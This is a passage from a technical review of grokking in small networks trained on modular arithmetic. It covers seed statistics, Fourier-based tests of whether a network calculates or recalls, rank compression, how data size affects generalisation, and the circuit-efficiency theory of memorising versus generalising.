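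Rounding may matter in larger networks too. *Grokking on modular addition*, one person's page of training runs, describes two runs at p = 113 with identical settings, seed and split. One learned four key frequencies and the other learned five, a difference the page attributes to rounding on the graphics card. Both generalised, with test accuracies of 100% and 99.84%.

The number of seeds a claim needs depends on the claim. A single run is enough to show that a network can generalise under some setting, provided the held-out score is sound. A success rate takes many more. The ranges below are 95% Wilson intervals, the kind Ootani uses, and give the true rates that are compatible with each result:

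| Seeds | If all runs generalise | If half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57–100% | – |
| 10 | 72–100% | 24–76% |
| 30 | 89–100% | 33–67% |
| 100 | 96–100% | 40–60% |

Five seeds per setting are enough to show an all-or-nothing difference. If two settings were equally good, a split of five successes against none would turn up about once in 126 comparisons. But five seeds can't separate four successes from three, which is the difference between the two-layer and eight-layer networks above. With ten seeds, Ootani treats differences below about 30 percentage points as noise. Smaller differences need 30 seeds or more, preferably with the same seeds under both settings. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan required 37 successes in 40 runs to count a network depth as succeeding, since that result puts the lower end of the confidence interval at 80%.

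The median delay is safer than the mean because it can include runs that did not generalise. The two-layer MLPs that generalised had a mean delay of 72,000 steps, mostly because of one very late run. The median over all five runs is 32,000 steps, regardless of whether or when the unfinished run would have generalised.

A seed can control the data split, or the network and optimiser. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) fixes the split with one seed in its standard experiments and uses ten others for the network and optimiser. This isolates the effect of the starting values, but the results then apply to one choice of training pairs. A claim about a training fraction in general needs several splits too.

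## Testing whether a trained network calculates or recalls

If the data is split properly, high held-out accuracy rules out a stored list of answers but doesn't identify the calculation the network performs. Low accuracy is even less informative, because stored answers can still outweigh the output of a partly learned rule. Two stronger tests use the network's internals. The first checks whether the weights are sparse in the Fourier basis, meaning that a few frequencies account for most of their size. The second, the strongest of the three, removes frequencies from the logits and measures how much the network's performance worsens.

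### Sparse weights are only suggestive

Nanda and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally large and close to 1 when a few dominate. In the embeddings of transformers that generalised with weight decay, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.80. They also trained transformers with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, instead of weight decay. Six of these reached held-out accuracies of about 99.6% or more with coefficients of only 0.19 to 0.26. Cosines of the kind the clock algorithm produces still explained 71% to 89% of the variance in their logits, so it would have been wrong to rule out the algorithm based on the embeddings.

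Fourier structure in the weights can also make a network seem to calculate when it has not learned the rule, as Mehendale and Chopra (2026) show in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*. They measured how strongly each neuron's weights concentrate on particular frequencies, using the Fourier inverse participation ratio. To compute it, one scales the sizes of a neuron's waves so that their squares add up to 1, then adds up the fourth powers. A neuron with a single frequency scores ½ (the transform counts each wave twice, at k and at p − k), while unstructured weights score about 0.02 to 0.03. In one-layer transformers trained at p = 97, the ratio rose before generalisation in nearly every run that generalised. It also rose in all seven runs that never generalised, and in five plain networks trained on shuffled labels, which had no rule to learn.

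### Keeping and removing the key frequencies

Removing components of the logits is a stronger test because it shows which ones the answers depend on. For a given answer c, the logits form a table with one value for each pair (a, b). A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites that table as a sum of waves in a and b, with 12,769 components when p = 113. The restricted loss is the cross-entropy when only the constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies are kept. The excluded loss is the cross-entropy when only the key frequencies are removed. Nanda and colleagues measure the excluded loss on the training pairs because a memorising circuit works only on those pairs. They expected a stored list to be spread across the whole range of components, so that removing a few would hardly affect it, whereas removing the key frequencies would break a rule built from them.

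| Network | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Low | High | High | Low |
| Mixed | Low | High | Falling | Rising |
| Generalising | Low | Low | Low | High |

Guessing gives a loss of log p, or 4.73 for p = 113, which is a useful reference point for a "high" loss. In the four extra networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with other seeds, the test loss was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, while removing them raised it to between 6.5 and 11.

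These measures are most useful for the mixed network, because its training and held-out losses look just like those of a network that has only memorised. However, researchers read the key frequencies off the finished network, so they can compute both measures for earlier checkpoints only after training ends.

### Why accuracy jumps last

Nanda and colleagues tracked restricted and excluded loss through their main run and divided it into three phases. During memorisation, the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high. The network was fitting the training pairs without the frequencies it would later use. During circuit formation, which lasted until about epoch 9,400, training and held-out loss stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose. During cleanup, which lasted until about epoch 14,000, held-out loss dropped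 suddenly. Restricted loss kept falling, excluded loss levelled off, and the sum of squared parameters, already in decline, dropped sharply. Networks trained from four other seeds went through the same phases. All five networks had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

Accuracy can lag behind the generalising circuit's growth because the network predicts the answer with the highest total logit. Suppose that, for one held-out pair, the memorising circuit adds 8 to the logit of a wrong answer and the generalising circuit adds 2 to the logit of the right one. The network predicts the wrong answer, and still does after the generalising circuit's contribution triples to 6. If all other contributions are zero, the restricted loss for this pair falls from about 2.8 to 0.2 over the same period, because it excludes the memorising circuit's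 contribution. The prediction becomes correct only when the memorising circuit's contribution drops below 6. As weight decay shrinks that circuit, this happens for many pairs at around the same time.

The team tested this by keeping only the key frequencies in the logits at each stage of training. The stripped-down network was more accurate than the full one, so the rule could already answer unseen pairs before the full network did. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never generalised, which suggests that no circuit for the rule had formed.

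Mehendale and Chopra repeated these measurements in 29 transformers at p = 97, all of which generalised. They lined the runs up by onset, the first step with at least 95% held-out accuracy, and averaged them:

| Held-out accuracy | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2.09 | 4.8 |
| 26% | 1.37 | 8.1 |
| 58% | 0.64 | 14.7 |
| 82% | 0.26 | 16.6 |
| 97% | 0.12 | 16.2 |

Assigning every answer equal probability would give a loss of 4.57 here. Excluded loss was already above this at 16% accuracy, about 3,000 steps before the onset, so the networks depended on the waves even to answer the training examples. Restricted loss had completed half its fall about 1,970 steps before the onset, and excluded loss had completed half its rise about 1,030 steps before it. The circuit therefore forms before the onset, as the three-phase account requires.

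The boundary between circuit formation and cleanup is less clear. Nanda and colleagues place the rise in excluded loss in circuit formation, while Mehendale and Chopra attribute it to the removal of memorising components, which is cleanup. The second reading fits the definition better, because excluded loss leaves out the key frequencies, so a stronger signal at those frequencies cannot raise it. It rises only if the rest of the output gets worse at the training pairs. The stored answers probably start to fade while the circuit is still forming, and the fading becomes visible in the accuracy during cleanup.

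Above 4.57, a higher excluded loss does not indicate a more complete rule. A network that had only lost its stored answers would score 4.57, and the values around 16 in the table mean that the leftover logits strongly favour wrong answers.

### Traces of the rule in a network that only recalls

A network may begin to learn the rule before it finishes memorising. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with one layer of 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the table for p = 97 and saved their weights when training accuracy first reached 99%. Held-out accuracy at that step was 0.00%, below the 1% expected from guessing. This is probably because each answer occurs only once in every row and column, so no training example that shares a number with a held-out pair in the same position has the same answer. A network that favours answers it has seen with those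 numbers will therefore always be wrong on held-out pairs.

For each neuron, Swaroop found the strongest frequency and the phases of the waves in its two lists of input weights and its output weights, then built a new network using only these frequencies and phases. The new input weights were square waves, which switch between +1 and −1 and resemble what the ReLU networks eventually learn, and the output weights were cosines. All waves had the same height, and all biases (constants that a neuron adds to its input) were zero. These rebuilt networks answered 85% of the held-out pairs correctly on average. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, so the rule came from information in the trained weights, in particular from output phases that match the sum of the two input phases.

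Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. This is true of the frequencies and phases, but the network still has to learn equal wave heights and near-zero biases, which the reconstruction supplied. When Swaroop kept the learned heights and biases instead, accuracy at this stage was between 37% and 63% across the tested settings.

The reconstruction also assumes one form of the rule. Networks with tanh neurons generalised with 99.6% accuracy, but their reconstructions had only about 1% accuracy even at the end of training, because many of their output phases are off by half a turn. A failed reconstruction is therefore only weak evidence that a network has no rule.

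These results are compatible with the three-phase account, in which the frequencies that later become key contribute little to the output during memorisation, because a network's weights can contain recoverable traces of a rule without the network yet using them to calculate. Nanda and colleagues measured what the logits contained, while Swaroop measured what someone could recover from the weights.

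### Rank falls after accuracy rises

If cleanup removes the stored answers, the weights should become simpler. One measure of this is the effective rank of a weight matrix, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. Any matrix breaks down into such directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Dividing each strength by their total gives shares, and

effective rank = exp( −sum of share × log(share) )

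Four equal directions give 4, while one direction with 97% and three with 1% each give about 1.2.

Several researchers had proposed that a pressure towards low rank causes grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested the timing first. All 29 transformers fitted their training pairs within 250 steps, but the onset of grokking ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. Rank fell early in every run as weight decay shrank the random starting weights, so they counted only falls after step 4,000. After that step, the rank of the neurons' input matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset, however late the onset came. In 28 of the 29 runs, this second fall began only after held-out accuracy had reached 10%. It reduced the rank by about 60%, compared with 15% to 23% in the seven runs that memorised and never generalised.

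Timing alone cannot settle the cause, so they also limited the rank from the start of training. To do this they wrote a weight matrix as a product of two smaller ones. Because this rewriting changes how training proceeds, they compared each capped network with one that had the same product form but no limit:

| Largest rank allowed | Neuron input matrix capped | Embedding capped |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 of 5 runs, step 14,100 | 5 of 5 runs, step 18,050 |
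| 32 | 5 of 5, step 14,350 | 1 of 5, step 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5, step 16,312 | 4 of 5, step 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5, step 16,417 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 1 of 5, step 12,500 | 0 of 5 |

Each step is the mean onset of generalisation among only the runs that generalised. The finished solution needs about 13 directions in the neurons' input matrix and 8 in the embedding, so most of these caps are high enough to allow it. None of the caps clearly made generalisation happen earlier. The embedding results are erratic, with a cap of 32 doing worse than a cap of 24, which can easily happen with five seeds. But across all the embedding caps, only 5 of 20 runs generalised, compared with all 5 runs without a cap, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 200 comparisons.

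Mehendale and Chopra call compression a signature of grokking, not its cause. Their results count against the idea that generalisation is delayed because the network must first reach low rank. They don't exclude a smaller role for compression during the transition, because capping the rank from the first training step may also prevent the network from finding the rule.

In a plain network with one layer of neurons, the product form alone moved the onset from about step 12,500 to about step 1,700. Adding a cap of 32 delayed it to step 4,100. The capped network still reached the onset about three times sooner than the original network, so the control without a cap was essential to show that the cap had slowed it down.

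Counting the directions a network needs to keep its accuracy can also mislead. In the same kind of plain network, the number needed to keep 99% of the accuracy fell from 110 to 65 soon after the onset. The number needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values stayed at about 122. The network still used nearly all its directions, but the right answer's lead had grown more than fourfold, so its predictions could stay correct after more directions were removed. In the transformers, however, the output-based count fell from 27–53 directions per matrix to 11–17 at the onset.

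### Values that have not settled

A network's embedding keeps compressing after the network starts to generalise, so a measurement taken at that point can differ from the final value. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured this difference in the embedding's effective rank. The main experiments trained two-layer networks at p = 59 for 200,000 steps, with the parameter norm fixed at a different level in each setting. When held-out accuracy first reached 90%, the effective rank was typically three to five times its final value. In transformers, it was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value.

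The error can also hide differences between settings. Two of Truong's settings had effective ranks of 46 and 48 when they grokked. One ended at 42 and never quite reached full accuracy, while the other ended at 12.

Truong reports that the rank took at least 10,000 steps after grokking to settle. This isn't directly comparable with Mehendale and Chopra's figure of 900 steps, because Truong dated the point at which the embedding's rank had almost stopped falling, while Mehendale and Chopra dated the steepest fall in the neurons' input matrix. The two studies roughly agree on a more comparable measure, the share of total compression that was complete when the network grokked. Truong found 87% for the embedding in transformers without layer normalisation, and Mehendale and Chopra's figure is 78%. Adding layer normalisation cut Truong's figure to 25%, although this comparison rests on only a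 few seeds.

A plateau in the curve can also be temporary. In some runs with weak weight decay, the rank stayed near 22 for a while after grokking, then dropped to about 4 as the parameter norm roughly doubled.

### Early warnings

To predict generalisation, a measure must rise in runs that are about to generalise and stay low in runs that never will. The Fourier inverse participation ratio does not stay low in runs that never generalise. Swaroop's traces have the same problem, because networks trained with 30% wrong labels contained them at memorisation but never generalised.

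Restricted loss can't forecast the transition because calculating it requires the network's final frequencies. Excluded loss has the same problem, but Nanda and colleagues suggest avoiding it by computing the loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. They also say they have no theory that predicts when the transition will happen. Truong cites a more recent measure, based on how well a network's Fourier components are synchronised, that reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. An early signal like this is useful only if it doesn't also appear in runs that fail to grok, so any such claim needs to be checked against a set of failed runs.

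### Judging a claim that a network "learned the algorithm"

1. Check held-out accuracy on pairs whose mirror image is also held out. The commonest error is to stop here, because a high score shows that the network does more than recall but does not identify its method.
2. Compare the sparsity of the weights with that of an untrained network and a memorising network of the same design. Without them, a rise that occurs in every run can pass for a sign of the rule. Low sparsity does not refute the claim, as the dropout networks show.
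3. Compute the loss with only the key frequencies and again without them, and compare both with log p. A low restricted loss shows that the waves are sufficient for the right answers, but the network may still store answers as well. A high excluded loss on the training pairs shows that it depends on the waves. Removing an equal number of other frequencies is a useful control. Even a clear result does not separate the clock from the pizza, since both use these waves.
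4. Repeat the measurements well after generalisation. Comparing two settings at their moments of grokking can make different solutions look alike.
5. If the claim is about a cause, look for an experiment that changes only that cause. A capped network needs a control in the same product form.
6. Distinguish a rule that the network uses from one that a researcher can reconstruct from its weights. Swaroop's rebuilt networks scored 85% when the networks they came from scored zero.

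## How the amount of data changes the outcome and the training time

The share of the addition table that a network trains on affects whether it generalises and how soon. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) shows this in small transformers, which took about 500 steps to memorise their training pairs, almost regardless of how many there were. Below a critical number of training pairs, they never learned to answer held-out pairs. At the critical number, they generalised after about 3,500 steps. With more pairs, this fell to about 500, so they memorised and generalised almost together.

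Power and colleagues found that final accuracy on their tables stayed at 100% over a range of training fractions and only the time needed to reach it changed, whereas in most machine learning less training data lowers final accuracy. Some networks generalise only partly. When Salah and Yevick removed pairs whose numbers differ by 1, 2, 5 or 8 from their mirror-free table for p = 53, their networks generalised only when the training set contained 80% of the remaining pairs, and accuracy peaked at 98.4%.

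The critical number of training examples depends on more than the task. It falls as networks get wider, according to *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024). *When Data Falls Short* uses distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, to speed up generalisation with fewer examples than that.

The training fraction doesn't determine the delay by itself either, because the same fraction of a larger table contains more examples. Song and Ye kept the fraction at half of the division table and varied the prime. They also measured how long networks of the same size took to memorise an equal amount of random answers. For a network with 200,000 parameters, their fitted curves give roughly these times, in passes through the training set:

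| | To memorise random answers | To generalise |
|---|---|---|
| p = 97 | 60 | 130 |
| p = 139 | 2,500 | 110 |

At p = 97 the network can memorise its training answers before it finds the rule, but at p = 139 it has far more to memorise and finds the rule first, so there is no delay. The curves predict that above p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193) no network of any size shows a delay in all ten seeds. Song and Ye still found five such cases at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none among the sizes they tried at p = 193, 197 and 199. Single runs on these larger tables can still show a delay, as 30 of 190 did at p = 199.

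### How steeply the time rises

Power and colleagues measured the effect of data most closely on the table for S₅, the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, rather than on addition. Each of the table's 14,400 entries gives the result of one rearrangement followed by another. For each training fraction, the team took the median number of steps that seven networks needed to reach 99% held-out accuracy. When the training set covered 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised this median by 40–50%. The networks still fitted their training sets within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and tended to fit smaller sets sooner. The team saw a similar exponential rise in training time with less data on every table their networks could learn.

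The 1% almost certainly means one percentage point of the table, or 144 pairs, so going from 30% to 25% takes five cuts and multiplies the time by 5.4 to 7.6. If it meant 1% of the current training set, the same reduction would take about 18 cuts and multiply the time by more than 400. Because the runs had a limit of 500,000 steps, the networks at 30% would then have had to generalise within about 1,100 steps, which is barely enough time to memorise.

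Because the curve is so steep, the boundary between memorising and generalising also depends only weakly on when training stops. Raising the limit from 100,000 to 500,000 steps would lower the smallest training fraction at which the network generalises by four or five percentage points.

More data does not make every task learnable. The team's networks failed to learn x³ + xy² + y even when trained on 95% of the table. Irregular rules alone don't explain this, because the networks did learn a table that divides x by y if y is odd and subtracts y from x if it is even. Addition has an advantage because the order of its inputs doesn't matter, and the same advantage appeared with x² + xy + y², which tended to need less data than x² + xy + y² + x.

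Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the effect of data together with that of other settings. The experiment covered 384 combinations of task (addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97), width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay, with one MLP run for each. Training diverged in 28 runs, and another 59 did not reach 95% held-out accuracy within 150,000 steps. The remaining 297 runs gave the fit

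T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where T is the number of steps needed to reach 95%, H the width, D the training fraction, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the training fraction therefore cuts the time to about a quarter.

Over the ranges in the experiment, the law gives an 11-fold change in time for the training fraction, 9-fold for weight decay, 5.5-fold for the learning rate and 1.5-fold for width, so weight decay matters nearly as much as data. Kataria concludes that data matters far more than width because data's exponent is nearly eight times as large as width's. But the exponents alone don't show how much each setting matters in practice, because the settings cover different ranges.

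In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, a companion abstract on the same runs, Kataria claims that the law lets people set training budgets without pilot runs. Kataria tested this by leaving out one training fraction at a time and predicting its results from the other three, using a fuller version of the law in which the settings interact. The predictions were accurate enough for a rough budget. Their median error was a factor of 1.5, and a tenth of them were off by a factor of more than 2.65.

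### Why the two measurements disagree

Under Kataria's law, cutting the training data from 30% to 25% of the table multiplies the training time by only 1.45, compared with 5.4 to 7.6 for S₅. Matching the S₅ figures would require an exponent of D between −9 and −11.

Much of the gap probably arises because the measurements were taken at different distances from the threshold. If, for illustration, the time were proportional to 1/(D − 0.22)², it would become infinite at a training fraction of 22%. The curve would be as steep as a power law with exponent −10 near D = 27.5%, but only as steep as one with exponent −2.9 near 70%. Kataria's networks trained on 30%, 50%, 70% or 97% of the table, so most of the data come from the flatter part of any such curve, and 25% lies outside the fitted range.

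The fit also leaves out the 59 runs that did not generalise in time. If these runs mostly had little data, as one would expect, leaving them out makes the effect of data look weaker than it is. Kataria fit another model that includes them, but reports only that its coefficients have the same signs.

The task may contribute too. Kataria's exponents for addition (−1.95) and division (−2.12) are close, but these two tasks are nearly the same for a network. S₅ is different, since no arrangement of its 120 elements around a circle turns the operation into adding angles. The type of network may also matter, because Power and colleagues used transformers, and Kataria notes that nobody has yet measured the exponent for networks with attention.

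Kataria's interaction terms also imply that data has a stronger effect when weight decay or the learning rate is low. Kataria describes the interaction with the learning rate the other way round, but the coefficient's positive sign implies this reading. Separating all these explanations would require training both types of network on both kinds of table, at closely spaced fractions between about 20% and 40%.

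### How many examples a larger table needs

Kataria's two tables are nearly the same size, so the fit cannot show whether a network needs a certain share of the table or a certain number of pairs. We can distinguish the two theoretically by deriving how the required number of pairs grows with p.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Why Do You Grok?* that the effect of the amount of data depends on whether the network's internal features change during training. They study networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Early in training, the features of such a network may barely move from their random starting values, which is called lazy training. The network then behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the answer for a new pair by comparing it with each training pair, using a similarity measure that does not depend on the training data. In rich training, the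 features change to suit the task.

A kernel method trained on fewer than C × p² pairs, for some constant C, provably has an average squared error at least half that of a network that outputs zero for everything. The proof relies on the numbers being bare symbols. Renaming them doesn't affect the learner, so it must do equally well on every renamed version of the table. But with n training pairs, a kernel method can only combine n fixed functions, which are too few to approximate every version unless n is at least a constant share of the table. A lazy network therefore needs at least that share, however large the table gets.

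This theorem is about squared error, which can be large even when the right answer always has the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture a similar result for accuracy but have not proved one.

A network with rich training can learn from less data. If no parameter exceeds a fixed limit, the number of neurons is at most proportional to p, and the correct logit is more than p above the runner-up on every training pair, then the error rate over the whole table is at most about √(p^(5/3)/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of training pairs therefore needs to grow only as p^(5/3), so the share of the table needed for training shrinks as p grows. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that networks with these properties exist, and their experiments with six primes from 113 to 613 support this rate of growth.

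Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, reduce the requirement to roughly p examples by replacing ReLU with a sine. Their bound is proportional to the number of neurons times p, and the number of neurons can stay fixed as p grows because two sine neurons are enough to compute modular sums exactly. The bound also covers ReLU networks, but with 512 neurons and p = 113 it comes to about 58,000 examples before constants. This is more than four times the size of the full addition table, so the bound provides no guarantee in that case.

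| Learner | Number of pairs | Share at p = 113 | Share at p = 613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method, squared error | at least C × p² | C | C |
| Rich training with bounded parameters | p^(5/3) is enough | 21% | 12% |
| Sine network of fixed width | p is enough | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The percentages leave out logarithmic factors and use 1 for the unknown constants, so only the trend from one column to the next is meaningful. The guarantee for sine networks applies to any solution that fits the training pairs, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

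Common training methods cannot learn modular addition from far fewer than p examples. Huang and Li prove that a learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to p if it treats all possible answers alike, as Adam and SGD do when the final layer starts from independent random values. Some such limit must exist because, with p/2 training examples, at least half the answers never occur, and the learner cannot tell these apart.

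### A boundary that stays in place

The experiments in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* do not show the required share shrinking. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition for 13 primes and ten training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination. They then repeated this for six primes from 149 to 397 and eleven fractions between 36% and 46%.

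They measured how strongly the network's internal activity on held-out pairs concentrates in a few directions, rather than its accuracy. Their measure, m, is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the five highest-variance directions to the variance in all the others. It rose with the training fraction, and as p grew, the rise became sharper but occurred at about the same training fraction.

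To locate the boundary, they borrowed a quantity from physics called the Binder cumulant:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets mean an average over seeds. U equals ⅔ when all seeds give the same m, and less when they differ. If tables of different sizes share a boundary, their curves of U against the training fraction should cross there. The curves crossed near 39% in the first experiment and near 42% in the second, and the crossing point did not drift significantly as p grew.

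The peak variation between seeds also kept growing with p, which favours a phase transition, like freezing, over a gradual change. However, Bi and colleagues compared this growth with only one simple formula for levelling off. They also leave open whether the transition is abrupt or continuous. At the two largest primes U became negative, which suggests an abrupt transition, but the seeds did not split into the two separate groups expected in that case.

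If the number of pairs required grew as p^(5/3), the boundary would have moved from 42% at p = 149 to about 30% at p = 397, well outside the range of the second experiment. This mismatch does not contradict Mohamadi and colleagues, because their theorem concerns how much data is enough for a network with certain properties, and a particular training run may need more.

The fixed training length may also have kept the boundary in place. Every run lasted 40,000 steps with 512 pairs per step. At 40% of the table, that is about 2,300 passes through the training set for p = 149 but only 325 for p = 397. Longer runs on the larger tables might have lowered the boundary. The 40% boundary does not hold for every network trained on modular addition, since the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied generalised from 30% of the table at p = 113.

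### When more data takes more steps

Above the critical number, more data usually means fewer steps. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports a task where this stops being true. The task is based on the Needleman–Wunsch method, which biologists use to align DNA sequences. The method compares two strings by filling in a table of scores, each of which depends on its neighbours. For two strings of five letters the table is 6 × 6, and a small transformer's answer counted only if all 36 entries were correct.

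The training sets ranged from 200 to 100,000 of the roughly 1.05 million possible inputs. The networks reached 98% held-out accuracy in the fewest steps with a training set of intermediate size, which the team calls a sweet spot. With larger sets, they still generalised but needed more steps. This slowdown did not occur with three-digit multiplication.

To find out why, So and colleagues attached to each answer four random bits that no rule could predict. With small training sets, the networks learned the 36 scores and the random bits at about the same pace. With larger sets, they learned the scores first, evidently because they had found enough of the rule to produce most of them. So and colleagues conclude that extra examples first help a network find the rule, but later mostly add small details that it must fit one by one. Each step used 160 examples, so one pass through the training set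 takes about 6 steps with 1,000 examples and 625 with 100,000.

This slowdown is unlikely to matter much for modular addition, where the answer is a single symbol and the rule leaves no further details to fit. It should appear mainly in tasks with long outputs, according to So and colleagues.

However, counting steps can exaggerate the benefit of data in modular addition too. Kataria's networks processed the whole training set at every step, so doubling the data doubles the work per step. Under Kataria's law, doubling the training fraction cuts the number of steps to about a quarter, but the number of examples processed only to about half.

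### Sums of many numbers

The mix of examples matters most when the task is too hard to learn from ordinary examples. The sum of 64 random numbers wraps around the modulus p about 32 times on average, and changing any one of them changes the answer. If networks train only on such sums, even their training loss may not fall in a practical amount of time.

One solution, by Saxena and colleagues, is to set many of the training inputs to zero. This leaves fewer numbers to add, but the training examples no longer resemble the test examples. In sums of eight numbers, only about 23% of the training examples have no inputs deliberately set to zero, while 93% of random test examples contain no zeros when p = 113.

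Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, keep the inputs unchanged and make some of the questions easier. With a fixed probability r, between 0.1 and 0.4, the network must give the sum modulo K × p instead of modulo p, where K is a whole number from 4 to 9. If p = 31 and the numbers add up to 70, the ordinary answer is 8. With K = 4 the larger modulus is 124, so the answer is 70 and nothing wraps around. This multiplies the average number of wraps by (1 − r) + r/K. With r = 0.4 and K = 5 the factor is 0.68, about the same as the ⅔ obtained with the zeros.

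With 100,000 training examples, this method gave 89.1% exact accuracy on sums of eight numbers modulo 31, where the method with zeros failed to learn. On sums of 64 numbers modulo 974,269, Kikuchi and colleagues counted answers as correct within a 5% tolerance. Their method scored 97.0% with 100,000 examples, while the method with zeros scored 9.5% with the same number and 93.9% with a million.

Not all of that last improvement can be attributed to the extra data, because networks with more data also trained for more steps. Every network made ten passes through its data in batches of 250, which took 40,000 steps with a million examples and 4,000 with 100,000. The two methods also gave the networks different amounts of information. The sum modulo K × p determines the sum modulo p and partly indicates how often it wrapped around, so each of those answers contains more information than an ordinary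 one.

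## Why small datasets favour memorising

Networks trained on too few pairs never learn to add, even though addition is consistent with every pair they see. Varma and colleagues explain this by comparing how heavily weight decay penalises memorising and adding. Their theory uses circuit efficiency, which is the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given parameter norm.

Cross-entropy loss pushes the logits to grow while weight decay shrinks the parameters, and training settles where the two effects balance. A circuit that produces large logits from small parameters is strengthened more by the loss and shrunk less by weight decay. If two circuits both produce correct answers on the training pairs, the more efficient one should therefore end up stronger.

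### What another example costs

Suppose one more pair is added to the training set after a network has finished training. A generalising circuit always answers the new pair correctly, so it can keep the same parameters and logits. A memorising circuit nearly always answers it wrongly, so the loss on that pair is high and the network needs a larger parameter norm to reduce it. As the training set grows, the memorising circuit should therefore become less efficient, while the generalising circuit should stay equally efficient.

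A memorised list of answers takes more space as the training set grows. Recording an arbitrary choice among 113 answers takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so the 3,830 answers in a 30% training set take about 26,000 bits. At the storage capacity that Song and Ye measured, the list would fill about 33,000 parameters. A list that ignores the order of the inputs could be about 15% shorter, since about 570 of the answers repeat those for the same inputs in reverse order. The rule takes the same space however many pairs there are. This comparison is only an analogy, because weight decay penalises the size of the parameters, not the information in them.

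With fewer than five training pairs, for example, storing the answers surely takes a smaller weight norm than computing them with sines and cosines. If the norm needed for storage grows with every pair and the norm needed for the rule does not, the two must be equal at some dataset size, provided the addition table is large enough. Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size. They expect grokking well above it and continued memorising well below it.

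### Three conditions for grokking

Efficiency explains which circuit wins in the end, but not why the other comes first. Varma and colleagues give three conditions that together produce grokking:

1. One circuit generalises and another fits the training pairs without generalising.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit is slower to learn.

These conditions were sufficient in a simulation that used two fixed lookup tables instead of a neural network. Both tables give the right answers on the training set. On the test set, one gives the right answers and the other gives confident wrong ones. Training changes only the weight of each table in the final logits. Each weight is the product of two factors. One factor starts at zero, and the starting value of the other sets how fast the weight can grow.

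| | Norm of rule / list | Starting factor of rule / list | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 1 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Falls long after training loss |
| Rule less efficient | 4 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Stays high |
| Equal speed | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | Falls with training loss |

In the first case, the generalising table had little effect until around step 2,500. It then replaced the memorising table, and the total norm fell.

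How completely one circuit displaces the other depends on how norm grows with logits. In a plain ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the outputs by c^κ. The simulation therefore gives a circuit with weight w the norm w^(1/κ) × P, where P is its norm at a weight of 1. Varma and colleagues prove that if κ is 2 or more, the lowest total loss gives all the weight to the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some weight, in proportion to

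P^(−2κ/(2−κ))

The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. The generalising table has half the norm of the other, so it should end up with eight times the weight. The strength of weight decay does not appear in the formula, because stronger decay shrinks both weights by the same factor.

The formula does not seem to describe real networks. In the discussion under their post on the paper, Varma and colleagues say they had expected norm and logits to follow such a power law in trained networks, but nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict it.

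They also don't explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn. Kaarel and Dmitry offer a plausible reason in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a published conversation. Storing one answer takes roughly one adjustable weight, so training can find it quickly. A rule needs many weights to work together, and until some of them do, the gradient hardly points towards it. Once part of the rule is in place, strengthening it lowers the loss on many pairs at once, and progress speeds up. But they note that many of the networks in Dmitry's experiments generalised before training accuracy had passed 50%, so the third condition often fails even in modular addition.

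### Measuring the two costs

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions of the theory, mostly with one-layer transformers of width 128 at p = 113. The first is that memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while generalising does not. Testing it requires networks that contain only one of the two circuits.

To get networks that only memorise, they trained on completely random labels. This random-label control has no rule to find, so one can assume that the whole parameter norm is used for memorising. To get networks that only generalise, they trained on large parts of the table and kept those in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)). They varied the seed, the dataset size and the weight decay, and recorded the parameter norm and the logit of the correct answer for each run.

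In the random-label networks, reaching a given logit took a larger norm when there were more examples, while in the trigonometric networks it took the same norm at every size. This matches the prediction, but the trigonometric networks all come from large training sets, so the flat line is largely extrapolated near the crossing point. Varma and colleagues also caution that a network trained on random labels may not store answers the same way as the memorising circuit in a real run.

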